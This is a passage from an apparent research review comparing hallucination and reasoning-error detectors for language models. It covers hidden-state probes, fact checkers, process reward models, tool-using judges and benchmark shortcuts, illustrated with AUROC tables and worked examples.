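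The detector tested on GSM8K was trained on more than factual questions. Four of its six training benchmarks are question-answering sets, but the other two are MBPP, a set of programming problems, and xLAM, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. Wrong code and wrong tool calls may resemble wrong calculations more than they resemble false facts. The result shows that training on varied benchmarks can prepare a detector for unseen word problems, but not which benchmarks were responsible.

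CHORD is designed mainly to transfer a detector between models. When Deng and colleagues trained on two model families and tested on a third, the four ordinary detectors fell to about 0.50 to 0.52, while CHORD averaged 0.804. Training and testing used the same benchmarks, so this experiment did not test transfer between kinds of error. Deng and colleagues caution that the two experiments together are not evidence that CHORD would work on a new model and a new task at once.

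These failures don't contradict the results of Obeso and colleagues, whose LoRA probes caught errors in other models' text with an AUROC usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of their score on their own model's text. Obeso and colleagues always passed the text through the model that the probe had been trained on. Deng and colleagues instead applied the learned weights to another model's hidden states, where a number in the same position can represent something else.

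### How a shared direction can exist when transfer fails

A made-up example shows how these results fit together. Suppose a model makes factual errors, mathematical errors and a third kind of error. Each wrong answer shifts the hidden state by 1 unit along an axis that all errors share and by 3 units along an axis specific to its kind of error. Answers also vary at random along every axis, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1.

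If a probe weights each axis by the average shift in its training data, its AUROC is:

AUROC = Φ( (w · δ) / (√2 · ‖w‖) )

Here w is the probe's weight vector, δ is the shift an error causes in the task being tested, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe trained on facts has w = (1, 3, 0, 0). Errors in mathematics have δ = (1, 0, 3, 0), so w · δ = 1 and the AUROC is 0.59.

| Probe | Facts | Mathematics | Third task |
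|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on facts | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Trained on facts and mathematics | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Shared axis only | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

*AUROC in the made-up example.*

A shared direction exists, but the probe trained on facts barely works on mathematics because it relies mostly on the stronger signal that only factual errors produce. Poor transfer between two tasks, like the result Azizian and colleagues reported, therefore does not rule out a shared direction.

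A probe trained on both facts and mathematics does very well on those two tasks but poorly on the third. If the shared axis is removed from the example, the joint probe still scores 0.93 on facts and mathematics, but its score on the third task falls to 0.50. Joint training therefore gives almost the same results on the two training tasks with or without a shared signal.

The joint probe of Ying and colleagues shows that one direction can separate true from false in all their datasets. That is enough for a single detector if those datasets cover everything a user will ask. It doesn't show that the datasets share one underlying signal, or that the probe would work on a kind of error left out of its training. Training on five types of truth was not enough to catch sycophantic lying before the researchers added it to the training data.

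Tests on tasks left out of training are more informative. Obeso et al. and Deng et al. both got results well above chance on unseen mathematics, which suggests that reasoning errors have something in common with the errors in the training data. The overlap could still be fairly narrow, such as uncertainty about a number, and neither result shows that it extends to arguments in words.

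## Checking claims against evidence and checking steps of reasoning

Most of the detectors described so far judge an answer using data from the model as it writes, such as token probabilities or hidden states. A detector can instead check only the text. Checking a fact, such as a birthday, requires an outside record, while a reasoning step, such as a letter count, can often be checked by redoing it. This difference is the best argument for giving each kind of error its own detector.

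### How a fact checker works

A typical fact checker splits an answer into claims and looks each one up. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, use a version of an earlier system called SAFE, which has three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic facts, each of which makes a single claim.
2. It rewrites every fact to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "it" with a name.
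3. It searches the web, up to three times per fact by default, and decides whether the results support the fact.

An answer with 20 facts can therefore take 60 searches. The language model also has to judge the search results, and the pipeline doesn't check whether the web pages are right.

Many failures come from the search for evidence. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that credited the theme from the television series *S.W.A.T.* to Michel Legrand and Al Burton, although Barry De Vorzon wrote it. The checker accepted the false answer when its search found no passage about the composer, and rejected it when the search found one. In another case, a missing passage led the checker to reject a true answer about a film's cast.

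### How a step checker works

A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a solution. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, describe it as a function that takes a solution with k steps and returns k numbers between 0 and 1, where a higher number means the step is more likely to be right. A common way to score the whole solution is to take the lowest number. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) locates the error at the first step that scores below 0.5. If four steps score 0.97, 0.94, 0.21 and 0.35, these rules give the solution a score of 0.21 and place the first error in step 3.

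Training such a model takes labels for individual steps, which are slow and expensive to collect by hand. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes how a system called Math-Shepherd produces them automatically. A second model continues the solution N times from the step in question, and the label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer:

label(step t) = (continuations that reach the reference answer) / N

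If six of eight continuations from a step reach the correct answer, the step's label is 0.75. The method needs questions whose answers a program can compare with a reference, which is probably one reason most process reward models were developed for mathematics.

### Two errors that cancel out

Suppose someone asks a model how much later the Golden Gate Bridge opened than the Brooklyn Bridge. The bridges opened in 1937 and 1883, so the right answer is 54 years. The model reaches that answer by making two mistakes.

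| Line of the answer | Fact checker | Step checker |
|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. | Supported | No error |
| The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1893. | Contradicted: it was 1883 | No visible error |
| 1937 − 1893 = 54, so it opened 54 years later. | Supported: the gap is 54 years | Wrong: the difference is 44 |

*A made-up answer with a false premise and an invalid step.*

The fact checker finds the false date. If it then looks up the gap between the two openings, it finds that 54 years is correct and misses the bad subtraction. The step checker catches the bad subtraction but misses the false date, because nothing in the text shows that the date is wrong.

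A step checker may still catch the wrong date if it happens to have learned the correct one in training. Zeng and colleagues' labelling instructions count a step as bad if it is incorrect, unverifiable or irrelevant, which covers false facts. Math-Shepherd's method would also tend to give the second line a low label, because continuations that subtract correctly from 1893 reach the wrong answer, 44. So researchers do train step checkers to mark false premises, but the checkers can compare those premises only with what they learned in training.

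### When the evidence needs a calculation

A fact checker can fail even with the right document if the document gives the figures but not the result. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving every checker the source text. In the table, CovidQA has medical questions about COVID-19, FinanceBench has finance questions that often need a calculation, and DROP has reading questions that need operations such as counting. MiniCheck and Lynx are models trained to compare an answer with a source. The other rows are general language models prompted to act as judges.

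| Checker | CovidQA | FinanceBench | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.881 | 0.504 | 0.648 |
| Lynx-8B | 0.977 | 0.743 | 0.648 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.908 | 0.608 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 0.783 | 0.567 | 0.523 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 0.876 | 0.830 | 0.762 |
| o4-mini | 0.942 | 0.889 | 0.763 |

*Macro-F1 with the source document supplied, from Liu and colleagues.*

Half the answers in each set are wrong, so guessing at random would score about 0.5. MiniCheck does no better than that on FinanceBench, although it does well on CovidQA.

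The two Qwen3-4B rows use the same weights and documents. With reasoning on, the model works through the problem in writing before giving a verdict. Its FinanceBench score rises by 0.26, but it takes roughly 1.8 times as long. This kind of checker has to find the right figures and then redo the calculation, so it checks both the evidence and the reasoning. That weakens the argument for separate detectors, at least when the evidence is already available.

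### Step checkers on mathematics

The usual test for step checkers is ProcessBench. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes it, the benchmark contains solutions that various language models wrote for four sets of mathematics problems, from GSM8K to olympiad level. Each solution has a label that gives the position of the first wrong step or marks the solution as fully correct. The benchmark's F1 differs from the one defined earlier. If a is the share of wrong solutions in which the checker finds the exact first error, and b is the share of correct solutions that it accepts, then:

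F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A checker that locates 60% of the errors and accepts 90% of the correct solutions scores 0.72. One that accepts everything scores 0.

In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared nine process reward models trained on mathematics with one they trained only on medical reasoning. The table shows some of these models.

| Step checker | Training data | ProcessBench F1 |
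|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Mathematics | 0.731 |
| Pure-PRM-7B | Mathematics | 0.567 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Mathematics | 0.565 |
| Medical checker (Qwen3-8B) | Medicine | 0.553 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Mathematics | 0.421 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Mathematics | 0.315 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | None | 0.108 |

*From Zheng and colleagues.*

In September 2026, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall result on the benchmark in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, although the paper's new method outperformed it on the MATH part. The paper attributes Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's overall result to its large supply of step labels.

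Finding the first error is harder than judging single steps. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested models on 100 artificial logic problems with seven to ten steps each. Gemini 3.1 judged 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first bad step in only 82.5% of the problems. The paper concludes that locating an error is a different skill from classifying steps. But the need to judge several steps correctly in a row might explain much of the gap. To locate an error in step 3, a checker has to be right about all three steps, and 0.941³ is about 0.83.

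### From mathematics to law and medicine

Process reward models trained on mathematics have mostly helped little in other subjects. Zeng and colleagues tested them on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the researchers chose an answer by vote, either counting every solution equally or weighting each one by its score from the process reward model. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, weighting raised accuracy in mathematics from 62.4% to 67.2%. Accuracy rose only from 35.9% to 36.3% in law and from 49.2% to 49.4% in history. Physics and chemistry, which involve a lot of calculation, gained 2 to 3 percentage points.

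Zeng and colleagues also trained a checker, VersaPRM, on solutions from all 14 subjects. In law, it improved on plain voting by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the mathematics checker, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. A checker can't pick a right answer that none of the solutions contains, so VersaPRM's gain shows that the law solutions left room for improvement, and the mathematics checker missed most of it.

Zheng and colleagues tested transfer to medicine more directly, by measuring whether checkers find the wrong steps. They started with correct chains of medical reasoning and had language models insert errors of 14 types, which 86 physicians reviewed. In one altered chain, an invented blood test result is used in several steps, but the final diagnosis is still right. The best mathematics checker caught 31.7% of the wrong steps, compared with 75.7% for the medical checker, which also accepted 95.2% of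 the correct steps in the same chains.

Transfer in the other direction, from medicine to mathematics, looks much better. Training on medicine alone raised Qwen3-8B's ProcessBench score from 0.108 to 0.553, higher than six of the nine mathematics checkers. The same training made Llama-3.1-8B slightly better than Qwen3-8B on medicine, but it scored only 0.252 on ProcessBench. Qwen3-8B therefore probably had much of the mathematical skill already, and the medical examples may mainly have taught it how to label steps. Training on symbolic logic helped less. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, 20,000 logic examples raised a model's average F1 on ProcessBench from 0.041 to 0.192.

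The medical checker also caught some types of error far more often than others, even though it had trained on all 14 types. It caught 97.5% of altered numbers, 67.2% of steps in which a false medical fact had replaced a true one, and 53.4% of missing prerequisites, where the altered chain leaves out a step that the argument needs. These results fit the idea that facts and calculations need different evidence, since a wrong number often contradicts the case description, while a false medical fact may not contradict anything in the text. However, the errors are artificial, and real mistakes may be harder or easier to find.

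Locating the first error remains difficult even with training on the right subjects. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a checker trained with step labels had an F1 of 0.495 on solutions to MMLU-Pro questions. A version trained only on whether the whole solution was correct scored nearly as high, at 0.460.

### Checking steps or whole solutions

Outside mathematics, scoring every step may not be the best way to check reasoning. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of checker on the same 14 subjects. Two scored each step and two scored the whole solution. In each pair, one checker returned a score directly and the other wrote out its reasoning first.

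The direct step checker beat the direct whole-solution checker on mathematics, as earlier research had found, but the two performed about equally across the 14 subjects. The checker that wrote out its reasoning and then judged the whole solution was the most reliable overall, while the one that wrote a verdict on every step was not competitive.

Lee and colleagues offer three explanations. First, a checker's mistakes add up over many steps. If it wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, it will reject about 10% of correct five-step solutions and 45% of correct 30-step ones. Second, a step checker that stops at the first mistake can't give credit to a solution that later corrects it. Third, the step labels for subjects such as law come from another language model and contain many errors.

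These results weaken the case for specialised step checkers in particular. A detector that reads an entire solution and writes out reasoning about whether it is correct is already close to a general judge.

### Scientist QA: known facts, wrong answer

A model can have learned every fact it needs and still combine them wrongly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., July 2026) introduced Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers ask it whether each man won the prize.

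The researchers tested four model families at two settings each and found error rates from 2.5% to 37.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its low thinking setting, answered both separate questions correctly for 76% of the pairs. It still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs, and these mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. Counting the facts in those pairs as known is slightly generous, because the questions are yes/no and a model that guessed would get both right a quarter of the time. Even so, missing knowledge can't explain all the errors.

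Hu and colleagues then tested detectors on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. They gave MiniCheck the full profiles of both scientists. One version checked the answer one-sidedly, while a contrastive version compared the two candidates.

| Detector | What it uses | All questions | Both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Repeated answers | 0.580 | 0.593 |
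| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 0.657 | 0.671 |
| Aiersilan-style probe | Hidden states | 0.646 | 0.730 |
| MiniCheck, one-sided | Profiles | 0.809 | 0.717 |
| MiniCheck, contrastive | Profiles | 0.987 | 0.926 |

*AUROC on Scientist QA, from Hu and colleagues.*

Semantic entropy does little better than guessing. The researchers explain that the model often makes these errors confidently.

The contrastive checker leads the best probe by 0.330 on the full set. All of that lead depends on the profiles, because MiniCheck can't run without a document. The one-sided check accounts for 0.152 of the lead, and comparing the two candidates adds the other 0.178. On questions where the model knows both facts, the one-sided check is slightly worse than the better probe. Evidence therefore helps on those questions only when the checker also makes the comparison that the model got wrong.

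This split is rough because no other detector in the table received the profiles. Hu and colleagues warn against treating the results as a like-for-like comparison. A fairer test would also give the profiles to the model whose hidden states the probe reads.

The profiles also make the task very easy. When Hu and colleagues put them in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The researchers had written the questions from the same profiles, so the profiles usually contained the deciding fact. A detector in ordinary use would have to retrieve the right pages itself and, for an open question, also come up with the rival answer. The 0.987 is therefore close to an upper limit for this kind of checker.

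### Fact verification and hallucination detection compared

In December 2025, Su and colleagues compared what they call "fact verification", which checks text against retrieved evidence, with "hallucination detection", which relies mainly on signals from the model. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B each answered 500 questions from each of six sets. The fact checkers were not given the right documents and had to search Wikipedia, while the other detectors used probabilities, hidden states or repeated answers.

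Neither approach was clearly better. On Llama's answers, the best detector based on model signals had a higher AUROC than the best fact checker on four of the six sets. On Qwen's answers, each approach did better on three. The comparison slightly favours model signals, because the best detector was chosen from 13 methods and the best fact checker from only four.

Fact checkers and detectors that rely on uncertainty tended to fail on different answers. When a method of one kind was wrong, a method of the other kind was right 63% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for another method of the same kind. Fact checkers failed when their searches found nothing useful. Uncertainty-based detectors again flagged correct answers because of their wording, such as a long explanation of why Foo Fighters formed before Awolnation.

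Su and colleagues built five combined systems, and at least one beat every individual method in 10 of the 12 pairings of model and question set. The simplest to explain accepts the fact checker's verdict when the evidence supports or contradicts the answer, and otherwise uses a measure of the model's uncertainty. Its AUROC averages 0.758 over the 12 pairings, compared with 0.690 for the best individual method.

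The average makes the gain look more dependable than it is. Each of the five systems came first at least once, so a developer could not have known in advance which to choose. On Qwen's answers to one set of questions that require linking two facts, the system just described scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

All six sets contain factual questions, although three require the model to link or compare facts. None tests mathematics or long arguments. The study is good evidence for using two methods to catch false facts, but it can't show whether the same combination would catch invalid reasoning steps.

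### One judge with a search engine and a calculator

The main alternative to specialised detectors is a general language model that judges the answer and uses tools for whatever it can't do reliably. It can search the web to check a date or run code to check a sum. Findeis and colleagues built such a judge in July 2025. It chooses tools that suit the answer, runs them and uses the results to reach a verdict. If no tool seems useful, it falls back on an ordinary judge.

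The researchers showed the judge pairs of answers and counted how often it picked the better one. Choosing at random would give 50%. The table compares GPT-4o with and without the tool system. The simple prompt contains only a request to pick the better answer, while the detailed one also includes an instruction for the judge to write its own answer first.

| Test | Prompt | GPT-4o alone | With tool system |
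|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Simple | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | Detailed | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | Detailed | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Simple | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Detailed | 88% | 93% |

*Agreement with the correct preference, from Findeis and colleagues.*

One design can therefore improve detection of both false facts and faulty reasoning. However, the gain on factual answers nearly disappears with the detailed prompt, so better instructions can provide part of the apparent benefit of search. In the programming test, GPT-4o alone did worse than chance. The wrong solutions came from GPT-4, and the researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have been biased toward text resembling its own. Running the code removed this bias.

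The tools did not always help. Findeis and colleagues also built a test from 116 school word problems, chosen because GPT-4o had failed to solve them, which makes it a harsh test of the same model as a judge. The judge with tools agreed with the correct preference only about 56% of the time, and GPT-4o with the detailed prompt and no tools did better. On simple programming tasks, where judges already did very well, the tools lowered agreement by up to 9%.

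The researchers examined 30 failures on general chat and safety questions, which the tools were not designed for. In nine of them, the judge had picked the wrong tool, for example by checking the facts in a reply to a dangerous request instead of preferring the reply that refused. In 18, it gave the wrong verdict with or without tools. Giving GPT-4o access to search and code without the surrounding system did not clearly improve its results on any of the datasets tested.

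Findeis and colleagues describe the tools as a trade-off in complexity and cost, and the tool steps used most of the computing in their experiments. Like the residual-stream detector, their test is limited because it involves choosing between given answers, which is easier than judging a single one.

Newer models do fairly well as judges of single steps even without tools. On Zheng and colleagues' medical benchmark, GPT-5.4 caught 79.0% of the wrong steps and had a step-level macro-F1 of 0.754. The best mathematics checker scored 0.627, and the checker trained on that benchmark scored 0.866. Other judges were much less balanced. QwQ-32B, for example, caught 85.7% of the wrong steps but accepted only 15.9% of the correct ones, which would make it useless as a warning system.

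Practice with tools may also make a model a better judge. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) asked models to judge their own solutions step by step. A model trained for general tool use did best, scoring 95.3 on AIME mathematics, 99.4 on programming and 81.1 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The lower science score is consistent with specialist facts being harder for models to check than calculations. But the models judged different solutions in each subject, so the difficulty of the subjects may also explain the gap.

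### Judges that already have the answer

Some very high accuracy figures for judges come from the much easier task of checking answers against a reference answer. Su and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B to label the answers in their comparison, giving it the reference answer and supporting evidence. Four students checked 1,602 of its labels and agreed with 97.4% of those that marked a hallucination and 99.0% of the rest. This shows that the labels are sound, but not that Qwen2.5-32B could detect the same errors in use, when nobody has the answer yet.

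The difference can be large. Zeng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B label the solutions used to train VersaPRM, and gave it the reference answer and definitions of good and bad steps in its prompt. In a check of 30 questions, the researchers agreed with 83% of the solutions it marked as correct and 70% of those it marked as wrong. When they removed both the answer and the definitions and labelled the same solutions again, agreement fell to 7% and 62%. The labeller must therefore have rejected most of the good solutions. It is unclear how much of the drop came from losing the answer, because the researchers removed both at once. Agreement would probably have fallen less with a stronger model.

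## How detectors compare across task families

If false facts and invalid steps need different evidence, detectors that use hidden states might do well on facts and badly on mathematics, while those that judge written reasoning might do the opposite. *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency* (Song, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports this split and uses it to argue for the paper's own combined detector. A much larger comparison from June 2026 does not reproduce the split. Some of the disagreement may come from the detectors themselves, but how researchers build and score their tests can also change the result.

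### The claimed split

The argument for the split relies on two detectors. HaloScope finds a pattern in the hidden states of unlabelled answers, uses it to guess which answers are hallucinated, and trains a small classifier on those guesses. V-STaR trains a language model to judge whether a written solution is correct.

In October 2025, Song and colleagues tested both detectors and three others on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and GSM8K. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the answers, and experts settled the cases where their labels differed.

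| Detector | What it uses | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | Hidden states | 0.793 | 0.815 | 0.704 |
| V-STaR | Written reasoning | 0.639 | 0.711 | 0.766 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 0.597 | 0.624 | 0.597 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Repeated answers | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.680 |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | 0.647 | 0.757 | 0.584 |

*AUROC on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, from Song and colleagues.*

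HaloScope beats V-STaR on both factual sets but loses to it on GSM8K. The same reversal appears with answers from Llama-2-7B, so it isn't specific to one model. But Song and colleagues overstate the problem in calling methods like HaloScope "blind to logical fallacies". HaloScope scores 0.704 on GSM8K, which is well above chance and higher than both sampling methods.

SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on hidden states and labelled answers, is about equally weak on all three sets, so using hidden states does not by itself make a detector better at facts than at mathematics. V-STaR is the only detector in the table that judges reasoning, so its results can't establish how such detectors behave in general.

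The gap between factual and reasoning scores depends on which factual set one compares with GSM8K. V-STaR's scores on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA differ by 0.072, more than the 0.055 between TriviaQA and GSM8K. For SelfCheckGPT, the two factual sets differ by almost 0.20. TruthfulQA is an unusually hard factual test for sampling methods because a model may repeat the same misconception in every sample.

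### Sixteen detectors on 17 datasets

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. The four main models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Each model answered the questions, and GPT-4o-mini compared the answers with references and labelled them as correct, hallucinated or abstaining. The study excluded abstentions. Every detector scored the same answers, and all the sampling methods used the same five extra answers to each question.

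The table shows six of the detectors. Question answering covers eight datasets, including TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, and mathematics covers GSM8K and SVAMP. MIND is another small neural network that uses hidden states.

| Detector | Question answering | Mathematics | Summarisation | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 0.606 | 0.640 | 0.517 | 0.650 | 0.621 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.833 | 0.666 | 0.712 | 0.932 |
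| MIND | 0.775 | 0.841 | 0.618 | 0.640 | 0.922 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.783 | 0.644 | 0.638 | 0.832 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | 0.737 | 0.810 | 0.644 | 0.554 | 0.665 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.509 | 0.521 | 0.666 | 0.602 |

*AUROC on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, from Li and colleagues.*

Six of the eight detectors that use hidden states do better on mathematics than on question answering, which is the opposite of what the claimed split predicts. HaloScope does so with all four models. Its advantage on mathematics comes mostly from SVAMP, the easier set, because on GSM8K alone it scores within 0.025 of its question-answering average for every model. (Its results need some caution, because the published scores for the two Llama models are identical on nine datasets, which looks like a copying error. The two Qwen models show the same pattern.)

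This comparison tests only half of the claim. None of the 16 detectors is a verifier like V-STaR, so the results can't show whether such verifiers do worse on facts.

With Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA's scores on question answering and mathematics differ by only 0.023, while its scores on summarisation and tool use differ by 0.266. Summarisation is hard for all the detectors, and the best reaches only 0.677. The labels may partly explain these low scores, since a one-sentence summary can be accurate and still differ from the reference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that correct answers missing from the references are difficult to label automatically.

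Methods that use more compute do not always do better. Perplexity beats SelfCheckGPT's NLI version on question answering, code and tool use. In a separate timing test with Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity took 4.5 seconds for up to 100 examples, while SelfCheckGPT took 441 seconds.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies include several of the same detectors and benchmarks, so their results can be compared directly.

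| Detector | Benchmark | Song: Qwen2.5-7B | Li: Qwen3-8B | Li: Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | TruthfulQA | 0.793 | 0.610 | 0.595 |
| HaloScope | GSM8K | 0.704 | 0.569 | 0.607 |
| SAPLMA | TruthfulQA | 0.597 | 0.857 | 0.769 |
| SAPLMA | GSM8K | 0.597 | 0.832 | 0.830 |
| Semantic entropy | TruthfulQA | 0.647 | 0.585 | 0.551 |
| Semantic entropy | GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.547 | 0.515 |

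*AUROC of the same detectors in the two studies, from Song and colleagues and Li and colleagues.*

HaloScope is clearly better than SAPLMA in one study and clearly worse in the other. On TruthfulQA, HaloScope's score changes by almost 0.20 between studies, and SAPLMA's by up to 0.26. Both changes are much larger than the 0.09 drop from TruthfulQA to GSM8K that Song and colleagues treat as evidence that HaloScope is weak at detecting reasoning errors. The studies used different language models and labels, and perhaps different versions of the detectors. Li and colleagues take HaloScope's hidden states from the last layer by default and use labels to choose its settings, but Song and colleagues do not explain how they set up either detector.

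Semantic entropy's results are more consistent. It does worse on GSM8K than on TruthfulQA in all three columns, and it is close to guessing on GSM8K in the larger study. The extra samples still contain useful information. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, measuring how similar the samples are in wording gives an AUROC of 0.723, and using their average log-probability gives 0.761, but grouping them by meaning gives only 0.515. This suggests that the problem is the grouping step, which works poorly when correct solutions reach the same answer by different routes.

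The choice of language model can also matter more than the task. SEP, a linear probe, scores 0.825 on mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B but 0.577 with Qwen3-8B. Results can differ widely even between two sets of word problems. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to judge its own answers, its scores had an AUROC of 0.640 on GSM8K and 0.999 on SVAMP, so the average of 0.819 is far from the result on either set.

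### What the larger comparison can show

Li and colleagues split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, which implies that they retrained supervised detectors such as SAPLMA for every dataset and model. SAPLMA's scores of 0.810 on question answering and 0.833 on mathematics would then be averages over ten separately trained probes. This is good evidence that one design can learn to detect factual and mathematical errors about equally well, but it doesn't show whether a single trained detector can catch both.

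Their scoring rule would also hide the failure of a single detector whose scores rise with factual errors but fall with mathematical ones. Like Orgad and colleagues, they allow the signal to be reversed on each test set, so such a detector could get a high AUROC on both kinds of error.

This rule also raises the scores of useless detectors above 0.5, especially on small test sets. HumanEval, one of the two code sets, has only 33 test answers. If 10 belong to one class and 23 to the other, which fits the published scores, random scores would average about 0.59 under this rule. The 95% interval for SAPLMA on HumanEval with Llama-3.2-3B runs from 0.561 to 0.944. The code column is therefore weak evidence of which detector is best.

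### Shortcuts in the test data

A detector may score high on a dataset by relying on a shortcut instead of detecting errors. A shortcut is a feature that separates right from wrong answers in that dataset but has no necessary connection with correctness.

Answer length alone can often identify the correct answer on TriviaQA and HaluEval. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*, the August 2026 paper on the detector that combines motion, region and direction, tests a rule that always picks the shorter of two candidate answers. The rule is correct 88.8% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.9% on HaluEval, compared with 50% for guessing. Wrong answers are on average 3.3 tokens longer on TriviaQA and 11.6 tokens longer on HaluEval.

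A second shortcut in HaluEval is that people wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones. A classifier that uses only the words in an answer, ignoring their order, separates the two with an AUROC of 0.966. A detector could therefore do very well on HaluEval by recognising machine-written prose, which would not help when a language model has written every answer.

These figures apply to benchmarks that supply both answers in advance. Li and colleagues use questions from the same two sources but have the tested model write its own answers, so the same model writes both the correct and the incorrect ones. Length could still be a clue if a model tends to write more when it is wrong.

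The August 2026 paper keeps the benchmarks on which the shortest-answer rule does worse than chance. This is a sensible minimum check, but it doesn't prove that length is uninformative. On FACTOR-news, which has four candidates per question, the rule is right only 1.4% of the time. One possible explanation is that the correct answer is usually the longest, in which case a rule that picked the longest would do very well. Another is ties, since changing one fact often leaves the length unchanged and a tie counts as a failure.

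### When the task gives away the answer

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues found a less obvious shortcut (*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, September 2025). They studied RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from supplied material and in which people marked the unsupported passages. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarising news and describing businesses from structured data.

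ReDeEP, a leading detector, combines measures of how strongly the model's attention heads draw on the source and how much the model's stored knowledge changes the output. On answers from Llama-2-7B, its AUROC is 0.732 over the whole test set but lower within each task, at 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summarisation and 0.395 on business descriptions.

A detector can rank responses fairly well by giving every business description a high score, because hallucination rates differ so much between tasks. In the test set, about 82% of the business descriptions contain a hallucination, compared with about 35% of the answers to questions and 34% of the summaries.

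Dubanowska and colleagues tested this with a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. Their published results imply that it flags 123 of the 226 wrong answers and 27 of the 224 correct ones. For a rule with only two possible scores, the AUROC is:

AUROC = (1 + share of wrong answers flagged − share of correct answers flagged) / 2

This gives (1 + 0.544 − 0.121)/2, or 0.712. The published scores on the same data are 0.704 for SAPLMA, 0.714 for SEP and 0.733 to 0.746 for two versions of ReDeEP. The rule cannot separate good business descriptions from bad ones, yet its score is close to those of detectors that need access to the model's internals.

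These detectors could easily work only by recognising the task, although the result doesn't prove that they do. The researchers trained a linear probe on the last token's hidden state to recognise the business descriptions, and it had an AUROC of 1.0.

### Broad detectors outside their training data

Dubanowska and colleagues then tested whether detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth would work on SQuAD, where models also answer questions from a supplied passage. The errors are similar in kind, and Llama-2-7B still generates the answers.

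| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| Random forest on hidden states | 0.699 | 0.503 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |

*AUROC of detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth, from Dubanowska and colleagues. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.*

All four detectors perform close to chance on SQuAD. Some of their success on RAGTruth probably came from recognising which task an answer belonged to, which would not help on a dataset with only one task. But the logistic regression also scored between 0.638 and 0.690 within individual RAGTruth tasks, so it had learned some real differences between good and bad answers. Those differences did not transfer to SQuAD.

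The researchers also trained detectors on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another. Logistic regression scored between 0.446 and 0.560. This is weaker evidence of poor transfer than it seems, because the same probes scored only 0.556 to 0.601 on the task they were trained on, so there was little signal to transfer. SAPLMA did better in one pairing than the paper's title suggests, scoring 0.653 on business descriptions after training on summaries.

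Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that researchers should aim for narrower detectors, such as one that checks whether a model knows a particular name. Their results support more caution about broad detectors, but they don't show that detectors should be divided between facts and reasoning, because none of their data involves mathematics or formal logic. Changing the dataset was enough to make the detectors fail, much as changing the subject to biology was in Azizian and colleagues' experiments.

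### One threshold for several tasks

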